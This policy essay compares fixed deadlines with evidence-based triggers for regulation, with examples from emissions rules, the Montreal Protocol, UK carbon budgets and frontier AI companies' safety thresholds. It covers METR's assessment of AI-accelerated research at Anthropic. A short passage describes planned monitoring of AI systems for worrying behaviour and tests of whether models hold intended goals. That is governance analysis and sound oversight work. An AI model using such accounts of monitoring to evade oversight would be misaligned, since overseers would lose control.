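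Sales figures suggest that carmakers respond mainly to nearer dates. A stricter emissions limit took effect over 2020 and 2021, and the share of new EU cars that were fully electric rose from about 2 per cent in 2019 to 9 per cent in 2021, according to the manufacturers' association ACEA. The limit did not change again until 2025. The share kept growing for two years, slipped to 13.6 per cent in 2024, and rose to 17.4 per cent in 2025. Subsidies, cheaper batteries and new models also affected sales, and Germany had ended its subsidy in late 2023. But the pattern is consistent with manufacturers saving some of their effort for years when a fine is close.

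In 2025 the EU slightly relaxed even the nearer deadline by letting carmakers meet that year's limit on average over 2025 to 2027. A poor first year would not lead to fines if they made up for it later. This kept some pressure on carmakers, since the total cut required was the same, but it also showed them that the EU may soften a limit once fines are imminent.

Governments have sometimes strengthened a commitment by moving its date earlier, as the United States did for quantum-safe encryption and the parties to the Montreal Protocol did for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A company deciding whether to invest needs to know which way dates tend to move and whether those that prepared early end up better or worse off.

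### AI dates now pending

Several prominent target dates for AI fall within the next year. This is how they stood on 5 December 2026:

| Date | What is due | Who has to act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An international agreement on red lines, meaning things AI must never do or be used for | Governments | A request from campaigners |
| 31 December 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | A voluntary commitment |
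| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for companies' internal controls | Participants in the US accord | Part of the same voluntary scheme |
| 23 November 2027 | A global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight | Governments | A request from the UN Secretary-General |

The first date comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists, launched in September 2025. It asked governments to reach an agreement with working enforcement by the end of 2026. That left about fifteen months, and such agreements usually take much longer. The Law of the Sea conference needed nine years to agree on a text.

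The American dates put into practice an accord that the six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported the details in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). It should be fairly easy to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but harder to judge the quality of the audits. The companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so the auditors may have to start planning without knowing exactly what standards the controls must meet.

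António Guterres made the UN request on 23 November 2026 and gave countries a year to meet it. The request does not specify how many countries must join or what the framework must contain, so governments could disagree in November 2027 about whether they had met it. Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press governments.

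## Whether reviews and triggers work in time

Fixed dates slip, but so do promises to review a rule or to act when evidence arrives. An adaptive rule prevents harm only if four things happen in turn:

1. Somebody measures the signpost.
2. Somebody recognises that it has reached the trigger.
3. Somebody with the duty and the power to act does so.
4. The action works before the harm occurs.

Along the Thames, the Environment Agency records water levels, compares them with a published trigger, has the power to raise the defences, and allows decades for large works. Few adaptive rules are as well supported at every step. If each of a rule's four steps independently has an 80 per cent chance of success, all four succeed 41 per cent of the time, slightly below the break-even point for waiting in the earlier example of a rule costing 40. At 90 per cent each, the figure rises to 66 per cent.

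### How seldom American agencies update their rules

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for American federal programmes that update old rules as knowledge improves and found 32 candidates. Eleven came from agencies' responses to a 1992 order by President George H. W. Bush, which gave them 90 days to examine all their existing rules. Lawyers, officials and others suggested twelve more, and the other nine were government-wide initiatives.

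The researchers checked whether officials had carried out each candidate programme and whether it had changed the substance of any rule. More than half failed this test. Six of the failures were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept them. They also found no sign that the aviation regulator had carried out a plan to ask the public which three of its rules were worst.

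To count as planned adaptation, a programme also needed a prior commitment to reconsider a rule from scratch and an organised effort to gather new evidence for that purpose. Some agencies had changed or scrapped rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff did not know of anyone using them to adjust a rule.

The five remaining programmes covered air-quality standards, aviation safety, the monitoring of medicines after approval, and nutritional guidelines for people and for animals. Even some of these were fragile. The medicines programme relied on busy doctors to suspect that a drug they had prescribed was causing harm and to report it. The nutrition reviews had become irregular after regular funding ended.

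The search was informal and may have missed good programmes, so five out of 32 isn't a success rate. The reasons for exclusion are more informative. In several cases a review was promised, but there was no sign that anyone had carried it out, and some agencies studied their rules without any evident attempt to adjust them.

Officials told McCray and colleagues that they avoided reviews because their budgets barely covered new rules and changing an old one could look like weakness. Companies often resist revision too. In IRGC's conference report *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), Oye explains that established firms have already adapted to the existing rules and fear that any revision will make the rules stricter. Where planned adaptation did exist, someone outside the agency had usually imposed it.

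In 2011 President Obama again ordered agencies to review their existing rules. Wiener and Ribeiro, in *Environmental Regulation Going Retro*, cite an assessment by the economist Joseph Aldy, who found that the effort had produced several hundred reviews. But very few of the administration's new rules were revisions based on a review, and very few required a future one. Reviews could have taught the agencies a lot, because fewer than half of the official forecasts of a rule's effects came within 25 per cent of the actual result, according to several studies that Wiener and Ribeiro cite.

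### Five-yearly reviews of clean air

The best-developed of the five programmes is the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) review of its standards for common air pollutants. In 1977 Congress required the agency to review them by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. Agency scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, a committee of outside experts checks their summary, and other officials then decide whether to propose a new limit.

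The agency has often been late. It should have finished nine reviews of particulate matter (fine airborne dust and soot) by the end of 2020, but it finished five, in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020. According to McCray and colleagues, several air-quality reviews began only after opponents sued and a court ordered the agency to proceed. The deadline still mattered because it gave those opponents grounds to sue.

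When the reviews did take place, they changed the standard considerably. The early standard covered all airborne particles, including visible black smoke. Research then linked illness more closely to smaller particles, so the EPA set standards for those under 10 micrometres across and later for those under 2.5. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. By one calculation, particle controls accounted for about two-thirds of the estimated benefits of all federal regulation, so the delays affected one of the government's most valuable rules.

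McCray and colleagues suggest that a review cycle longer than five years might be adequate because the science advances slowly. That is reasonable for air pollution, where researchers may follow patients for decades. A similar delay would do more damage in AI, which changes faster. At the end of 2018, eight years before the end of 2026, OpenAI had published only the first of its GPT models.

A review held on time can also fail if its conclusion depends on who is in office. In 2012 the federal government set fuel-economy standards for cars up to 2025 and promised a mid-term review. By 2016 oil was far cheaper than officials had assumed, and the IRGC report predicted that the review would be politically difficult. The EPA confirmed the standards in January 2017, a week before President Trump took office and more than a year ahead of its deadline. In 2018 the agency's new leadership reached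 the opposite conclusion, and in 2020 the government weakened the standards. Officials measured fuel prices and technology carefully both times, but they disagreed about whether the evidence called for a change.

All five programmes in the 2010 survey reduce this problem by separating the people who assess the evidence from those who decide the rule. American air-crash investigators once worked inside the transport department. In 1974 cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners, and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the investigators' advice. Congress made the investigators independent the next year. They cannot order changes, but the authorities have adopted more than 80 per cent of their recommendations.

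### Whether sunset clauses make legislatures look again

The IRGC report describes sunset clauses as a powerful way to stop rules becoming outdated, and gives American tax breaks for wind power as an example.

The expiry clause in the main US tax credit for wind power created uncertainty without leading to much re-examination. Congress let the credit lapse in the middle of 1999 and again at the end of 2001 and 2003, and each time renewed it within months as part of a wider bill. New installations fell by roughly three-quarters or more in the year after each lapse because developers could not count on the credit.

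Surveillance law provides examples of both routine renewal and real scrutiny. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act to expire in 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending one of the other two, which the government was using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Legislators did not know what they were voting on until Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed the practice in 2013. The provision's expiry date forced another vote in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

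Re-examination also has to be funded. About three dozen American states adopted sunset laws for their agencies in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much time. Texas, which assigned the reviews to a commission with its own staff, has kept its system and abolished dozens of agencies. These cases suggest that an end date works best when someone has the money and information to examine the rule before that date, though they don't show how often renewal is routine.

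### How adaptive the EU's digital laws are

European legislators have put review dates into nearly all their recent laws on digital technology. Schrepel examined eight of these laws from 2022 to 2024, including the AI Act, using 14 criteria based on his definition of an adaptive law.

Most of the laws require regulators to gather information, and most require a review every three to five years. The AI Act goes further by requiring the European Commission to reconsider the Act's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, and much of the rest every four years. It also created an advisory board that can recommend changes.

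The laws are weaker on triggers. Only the AI Act and the Chips Act, which supports semiconductor production, define indicators of how well they are working. The AI Act's indicators include whether national regulators have enough resources and how many small companies enter the market. But neither law sets a trigger, meaning a level at which the Commission must propose a change. Under all eight laws, only the Commission can start a revision. If its staff are busy or its leaders unwilling, national regulators who see a problem can do little more than advise.

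Schrepel also criticises the Chips Act and the Cyber Resilience Act because their review clauses do not empower the Commission to propose amendments. This matters less than he implies, since the EU's treaties already give the Commission that power. More importantly, his measure covers the wording of the laws and not what officials do. The AI Act does well on this measure, yet the Commission twice missed its deadlines for guidance on high-risk systems.

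The AI Act also shows that a draft is much easier to adapt than a law. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no single purpose, so Parliament added rules for general-purpose models, with stricter duties above a threshold of computing power. Schrepel argues that Parliament could do this only because the Act was still a draft. The EU has since amended the Act in about eight months, but mainly to move dates, which is simpler than redesigning the law.

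### How AI developers have rewritten their thresholds

AI companies can change their if-then commitments much faster than a legislature can change a law. This helps when a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing, but it also lets a company move a threshold that has become inconvenient.

Anthropic and OpenAI first published such policies in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. All three have since revised them. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, and reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation later that year, so not every revision has loosened the policies.

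Anthropic has changed both the thresholds and the promises in its policy. In October 2024, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher was enough to reach the policy's threshold for automated research. In the version dated July 2026, the corresponding test is whether a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also now separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

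The companies' thresholds for AI-assisted research are also hard to compare:

| Policy | Pace or ability that meets the threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the progress per year, with AI plausibly a substantial cause | The pace without significant help from AI |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Substantially faster progress, for example twice as fast | 2020 to 2024 |
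| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | As if every researcher had a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | 2024 |

Doubling the pace would meet Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, but fall far short of OpenAI's "Critical" level. An announcement that one company has crossed its threshold is therefore weak evidence of how far its rivals have progressed.

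Outsiders struggle to check whether a company has crossed its own thresholds. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on a survey of how its staff used AI, and on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and judged that it did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. The survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

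### METR's study of Anthropic

METR then got much closer access to Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it. The evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use those models.

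Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was for well-specified tasks, whose results a tester can easily grade. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence came from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an unusually slow period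 before late 2025 could exaggerate the later speed-up.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much was due to AI.

In informal polls, employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. It may seem odd that this only doubled the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both figures could be right. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power, so if AI speeds up only the methods, these must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods in turn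 takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally:

speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. The model is very rough and the poll is weak evidence, but the estimate shows that a company watching only the overall pace could miss a large change in how its researchers work.

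The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

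Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help rivals do the same. But the same reason would apply to almost any good evidence that a company had crossed this threshold. A company could let a government body inspect the evidence in confidence, the way air-crash investigators inspect manufacturers' records. Those investigators can also compel people to hand over evidence, whereas METR depended on Anthropic's consent.

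### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's statements changed within weeks. The company was preparing to go public, so it had to describe its risks in a filing with the US securities regulator. Zinner compared successive versions of the filing.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports publicly that AI and other factors have sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. |
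| 26 October | In its first public filing, it warns that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. |
| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate of about twice the earlier pace. |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, but calls this uncertain. |
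| 10 November | It declares the threshold met, on the basis of future models and its overall rate of progress. |

The August figure was closer to the threshold than readers of the public version of the report could tell. From the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

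Anthropic may have recognised the threshold crossing about four months late. At twice the old pace, the company would have made as much progress in those four months as it previously made in eight. The faster progress is, the more of it happens during any delay in measurement, including the eleven weeks that METR's careful study took.

The disagreement is partly about the wording of the threshold. The policy compares the current pace of progress with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it had seen before AI contributed much. It also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that further acceleration seem likely. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met these conditions. On the likelihood of further acceleration, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams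 Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. That would miss the threshold if AI had to double the pace by itself, but the policy requires only that AI be a substantial cause of the doubling. The comparison with other developers' models is a better reason for doubt, because a speed-up of 1.4 would not meet the threshold on either reading.

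Anthropic avoided having to settle this because its policy applies when the company will "observe or expect" the doubling, and it relied on expecting it. In the filing, Anthropic does not specify which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the expectation is sound.

### What a forecast gains and loses as a trigger

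The main advantage of acting on a forecast is that it leaves more time to prepare. A benchmark trend shows faster progress only after researchers have made it and tested the resulting models. If a safeguard takes a year to build and evidence of an acceleration takes six months to become clear, a company that waits for that evidence will have the safeguard eighteen months after the acceleration began. A company that correctly predicts the acceleration a year ahead can have it ready at the start.

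The price is false alarms, because forecasters will sometimes expect an acceleration that doesn't come. In the earlier example of a rule costing 40, the technology has a 70 per cent chance of being harmless. Suppose a trigger based on observation works in time only 40 per cent of the time, while one based on a forecast works 80 per cent of the time but also fires for a share f of harmless technologies. The expected costs are:

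- observation: 40.8
- forecast: 21.6 + 28f
- imposing the rule at once: 40

Acting on the forecast leads to the smallest loss as long as it gives a false alarm for fewer than about two-thirds of harmless technologies. Even a forecaster who often gives false alarms could therefore be worth listening to when the harm is large and proof tends to arrive late.

But the calculation assumes an honest forecaster. A company that would lose money by reaching its threshold can forecast slower progress, and outsiders cannot prove the forecast wrong until the protection is already late. A trigger based on measurements is harder to evade this way if someone independent does the measuring. A safer rule would let a forecast start the protection early but would not let a reassuring forecast delay it once the measurements have crossed the threshold. The words "observe or expect" allow this, but Anthropic still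 judges both what is observed and what is expected.

In this case the company forecast the less convenient result in a document that could expose it to lawsuits if it misled investors. That gave it a reason for candour that a voluntary policy does not provide. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### What happens after the declaration

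Recognising a trigger achieves little if the agreed response is weak. Anthropic's policy calls for "eyes on everything", in which the company records critical development work and uses AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models have the intended goals, and reports that outsiders can review. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

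None of these plans requires Anthropic to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that the company will not limit the pace of its development unless the rest of the industry does too. He also notes that the filing presents using AI to improve AI as central to Anthropic's business. Lifland and colleagues think the same evidence makes an industry-wide pause urgent. So people who agree that a threshold has been met can still disagree about what should follow.

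Anthropic reasonably argues that slowing down alone might put a less careful company in front. That is a reason to give governments the power to act on all developers at once. It also means that the trigger currently depends on a company that wrote its own duty and has no power over its rivals. Nobody can yet say whether the planned safeguards will work in time, because Anthropic has only just begun to decide what they involve.

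### The case for imperfect triggers

Defenders of adaptive governance reply that a trigger can be useful even if it doesn't compel action, because it gives institutions something definite to prepare for. Few of them want an automatic response anyway, and researchers at RAND have cautioned against automatic tripwires.

The clean-air reviews support this reply. McCray and colleagues argue that researchers and funders have little reason to study a rule everyone regards as settled. A promised review gives them a reason, even if the review comes late. The ten-year research programme on particles, for example, was aimed at reviews that Congress had already required. Similarly, air-crash investigators keep teams ready to travel without knowing when or where the next accident will happen.

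Anthropic's threshold had some of the same effects. Because the company had defined a doubling in writing, METR knew what to measure, and Cotra could argue in public that the threshold had been crossed. METR was criticising a staff survey in May and by November had spent eleven weeks inside the company. Outsiders could have done much less with a vague promise to watch for rapid progress. The IRGC report says that regulators often need a clearly defined event before the public will accept a reform, and crossing a declared threshold could serve as one.

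This is a good argument for triggers, but only if the preparation is real and visible. The highway safety agency produced a series of studies but apparently did not use them to change its rules. To benefit from Anthropic's declaration, a government would need officials who could inspect the redacted evidence and a law specifying what they could then require.

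## Plans that combine dates with triggers

A law can set a date and also specify how new evidence may change it. The date applies unless someone changes it, and new evidence can lead to earlier action. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and Britain's Climate Change Act have both worked roughly this way for many years. Both combine dates with scheduled assessments rather than automatic triggers, so they are evidence of how well governments can adjust dates to new knowledge, but not of how well an automatic trigger would work.

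### How governments tightened the Montreal dates

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Its original text, which Britain printed as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required each country to freeze its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989. Countries then had to cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Developing countries that consumed few CFCs had ten more years to comply.

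Starting in 1990, and at least every four years after that, governments had to reassess these limits with advice from expert panels. They could then change the timetable for any chemical already on the treaty's list. If they could not reach consensus, two-thirds of the countries voting could decide, as long as those countries accounted for at least half of total consumption. The decision bound every member, including those that had voted against it, and took effect six months after formal notice without needing ratification by any parliament.

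The default also favoured action, since the 1998 cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the countries voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Blocking that cut required a broader coalition than adopting a new one.

Governments used the procedure twice in the protocol's first four years. In London in June 1990, they agreed that developed countries would stop using CFCs by 2000. The decision, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), also scheduled a review for 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". At that review, in Copenhagen, governments moved the end date to 1996, with an exemption for uses they agreed were essential (UN Environment Programme, *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting*, 1992).

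| Year | Limit in the 1987 text | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 100%, then 80% from July | 100% | 100% |
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1998 | 80%, then 50% from July | 15% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are shares of a developed country's 1986 consumption. Over these eight years, the original limits would have allowed total consumption of 5.75 times that amount. The London limits cut this to 3.45 times, and the Copenhagen limits to 1.5 times.

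The London meeting dropped the small cut due in 1993, but otherwise both revisions made the CFC limits stricter. A company that had put off investing in the hope of a postponement would have guessed wrong. This flexibility also meant shorter notice for companies. After Copenhagen, they had about thirteen months to prepare for a 75 per cent cut in 1994, when the previous timetable had required no cut until 1995.

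New evidence only partly explains the change. According to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*, ozone over northern Europe had been 20 per cent below normal in January 1992, and reports of faster depletion spurred the meeting to act. But *Copenhagen delegates advance phaseout of ozone depleters*, in the trade magazine Chemical Week, reports that the new dates matched plans the United States and Europe had already announced that year. The procedure let the leading countries quickly make their own plans binding on every member. This case is weaker evidence that a treaty could impose earlier dates against those countries' wishes.

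The quick procedure also covers only chemicals already on the list. A United Nations handbook on the protocol distinguishes these adjustments from amendments, which can add new chemicals but bind only the countries that ratify them. Limiting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs, therefore required an amendment. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but some warm the climate thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide, molecule for molecule. Governments agreed to the amendment in 2016, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022. An AI treaty could have the same problem with a dangerous method that its drafters did not foresee.

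### Which of Montreal's conditions AI shares

CFCs were unusually easy to control for several reasons. According to law course notes titled *LAWS666 — Unit 10 — Background and Issues*, only a limited number of factories could make them in the late 1980s, so governments could monitor production. This is partly true of AI, since a handful of companies train the most capable models and even fewer make the chips. But anyone can copy a model once its developer has published the weights. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

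Substitutes for CFCs were also available, although accounts differ on how much the treaty contributed to this. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) describes how DuPont, a leading CFC producer, argued for years that alternatives were technically impossible, then announced workable ones shortly after governments signed. Others say that DuPont backed controls only once it had substitutes to sell. Both accounts could be true if the company already knew of promising chemicals but had no reason to build factories for them while CFCs stayed legal and cheap.

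A specialised AI system can replace a general one for some purposes, but nobody knows how to build a safe substitute that would do everything companies want from superintelligence. The lack of a substitute is a serious obstacle to a phase-out. It matters much less for an audit duty, which lets companies keep selling their products.

Governments could also measure what they were limiting. Under the protocol, they multiply each chemical's tonnage by its ozone-depleting potential, which puts different chemicals on one scale. But researchers in the 1980s had not settled how some of the chemicals affected ozone or how badly ultraviolet light would harm people, according to *World Ozone Day*, from the German development institute IDOS. Governments could start with modest cuts because they had a way to deepen them later.

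Computing power is the easiest thing to measure in AI, but the World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) cautions that "compute is not harm", and AI has no equivalent of ozone-depleting potential. AI policy is also much broader than the Montreal Protocol, whose success *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) attributes partly to its clearly defined scope. International meetings on AI cover topics from catastrophic risk to economic opportunity.

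Funding also helped the Montreal Protocol. The current treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), provides for a fund, paid for mainly by richer countries, that covers developing countries' agreed extra costs. Governments could choose to provide similar funding for AI. The World Economic Forum article suggests auctioning permits for computing power and using the revenue to pay for audits and testing in countries that lack them.

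AI is therefore a poor candidate for a worldwide phase-out on the Montreal model. Governments could still copy the voting procedure for a narrower purpose, such as updating the list of tests that auditors must run.

### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain's Climate Change Act links a distant emissions target to nearer ones. Parliament sets a carbon budget, a legal limit on emissions, for each five-year period twelve years before it starts. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends the limit and reports to Parliament on progress every year. The figures below come from the government's page *Carbon Budgets*.

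| Period | Year of the order | Limit, million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 2009 | 3,018 | Met by 1% |
| 2013–17 | 2009 | 2,782 | Met by 14% |
| 2018–22 | 2009 | 2,544 | Met by 15% |
| 2023–27 | 2011 | 1,950 | Well on track |
| 2028–32 | 2016 | 1,725 | Not yet begun |
| 2033–37 | 2021 | 965 | Not yet begun |
| 2038–42 | 2026 | 535 | Not yet begun |

This record is much better than that of most long-range targets, but policy was not the only cause. The first period included a deep recession and the third included the pandemic. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) attributes almost half of the fall in emissions since 2008 to electricity supply. That sector now produces only 7 per cent of emissions, so future cuts must come mainly from transport, heating, industry and farming.

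The later targets look harder. Emissions fell by 1.8 per cent in 2025, to half their 1990 level. Britain has promised under the Paris climate agreement to cut them to at least 68 per cent below the 1990 level by 2030, and the committee thinks the pace of cuts must almost double to keep that target achievable. The government's plan of October 2025 falls well short of it.

Setting budgets so far ahead gives companies time to invest, but the budgets can become outdated. When Parliament adopted net zero in 2019, it had already set the budgets up to 2032 to suit the old, weaker target. The first budget in line with net zero starts in 2033. The Act lets ministers alter a budget if circumstances change significantly, but they left the earlier ones unchanged, and the committee now advises that Britain must cut emissions by more than those budgets require. A twelve-year lag would be far worse in AI.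 A legislator setting limits in 2014 for the AI systems of 2026 would not have known about large language models.

The seventh budget tested whether the procedure would hold up without political agreement. Parliament had to approve it before 30 June 2026 (techUK, *UK government proposes seventh carbon budget*). The energy secretary, Ed Miliband, laid the draft order before the House of Commons on 2 June (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 2nd June 2026*, 2026), and it became law on 24 June (Climate Change Laws of the World, *The Seventh Carbon Budget*, 2026).

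Holder (2026) reports in *'A decisive moment'* that the order passed the Commons by a comfortable majority, with the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed. Nearly every MP who voted in 2008 had supported the Act, but in October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal it. The deadline made Parliament vote on time and the committee gave it a number to vote on, but neither can stop a later Parliament from abolishing the system.

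### Matching measures to evidence

A government planning for AI has to choose which measures should wait for evidence, and for what kind. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues sort policies into three groups:

| Policy | When to act | What to build first |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When tests show a dangerous capability | Access to unreleased models, and staff able to test them |
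| Research, infrastructure and training | All the time, whatever the forecasts | Steady funding |
| Jobs and welfare | When job losses, wages or productivity show an effect | Funds for unemployment insurance, retraining places, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs |

Security measures must be in place before a product launches, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Sarma and colleagues think these measures should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research should continue even when forecasts change, because programmes take years to mature and stopping and restarting them wastes money.

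Governments can adjust labour policy in response to observed effects because job losses usually build up over years. But they need years of legislation and administrative work before they can pay larger benefits or retrain many people, so they need an early date for setting up these programmes and a later trigger for using them. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that even this approach could fail if AI automated a large share of office work at once, because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain people for.

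Sarma and colleagues also caution against automatic "trip wires" and would rather use indicators to structure regular assessments. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about their significance when a model crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

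The history of exams and benchmarks is weak evidence for this advice, because governments had not attached any response to those milestones, so nobody should have expected one. The other reasons are stronger, especially against drastic automatic responses. A test that wrongly shuts down an industry does far more damage than one that makes companies pay for unnecessary audits, so a legislature would reasonably want people to decide on a shutdown.

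Xavier proposes a more automatic framework for public institutions, in which agreed warning signs would trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. Officials would also review the arrangements every three or six months. Nobody has tested the framework. Sarma and colleagues agree that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrived in the late 2020s. They also accept triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

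### The audit rule in three futures

Suppose a legislature passes an audit duty at the end of 2026 on these invented terms:

- The duty begins on 1 January 2030.
- If a public testing body finds that a model has passed a set capability threshold, the duty begins six months later, should that be sooner.
- The testing body reviews the threshold and the content of the audits every year.
- If nobody does anything, the 2030 date stands and the duty continues.

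Suppose also that the first audit takes six months and that some model passes the threshold eighteen months before transformative AI arrives. The table shows when the first audit reports would appear if transformative AI arrived at the end of 2028, 2036 or 2050.

| Rule | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2036 | Arrival in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | 18 months too late | 6½ years before | 20½ years before |
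| Trigger only | 6 months before | 6 months before | 6 months before |
| Date and trigger | 6 months before | 6½ years before | 20½ years before |

In the 2028 future, a model passes the threshold in July 2027, the duty begins in January 2028 and the first reports appear in July 2028. The fixed date does not help, and the yearly review helps little because the only one before transformative AI arrives takes place after the model has passed the threshold.

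If transformative AI arrives in 2036, most of the plan's benefit comes from the date. It gives auditors five and a half years of practice before the threshold is crossed, and the testing body can use what they learn to improve the audits. If the plan had only the trigger, inexperienced auditors would have to examine the most dangerous models ever built, with six months left to correct any fault they found.

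The trigger alone does best in the 2050 future, where it avoids twenty years of audits. If audits cost the industry $100 million a year, that saves $2 billion, compared with $600 million in the 2036 future. But the threshold would have to remain a good measure of danger from 2026 until 2049, with no yearly review to update it. Under the combined rule, companies may spend years paying for audits of little value unless the reviews lead the legislature to narrow the duty.

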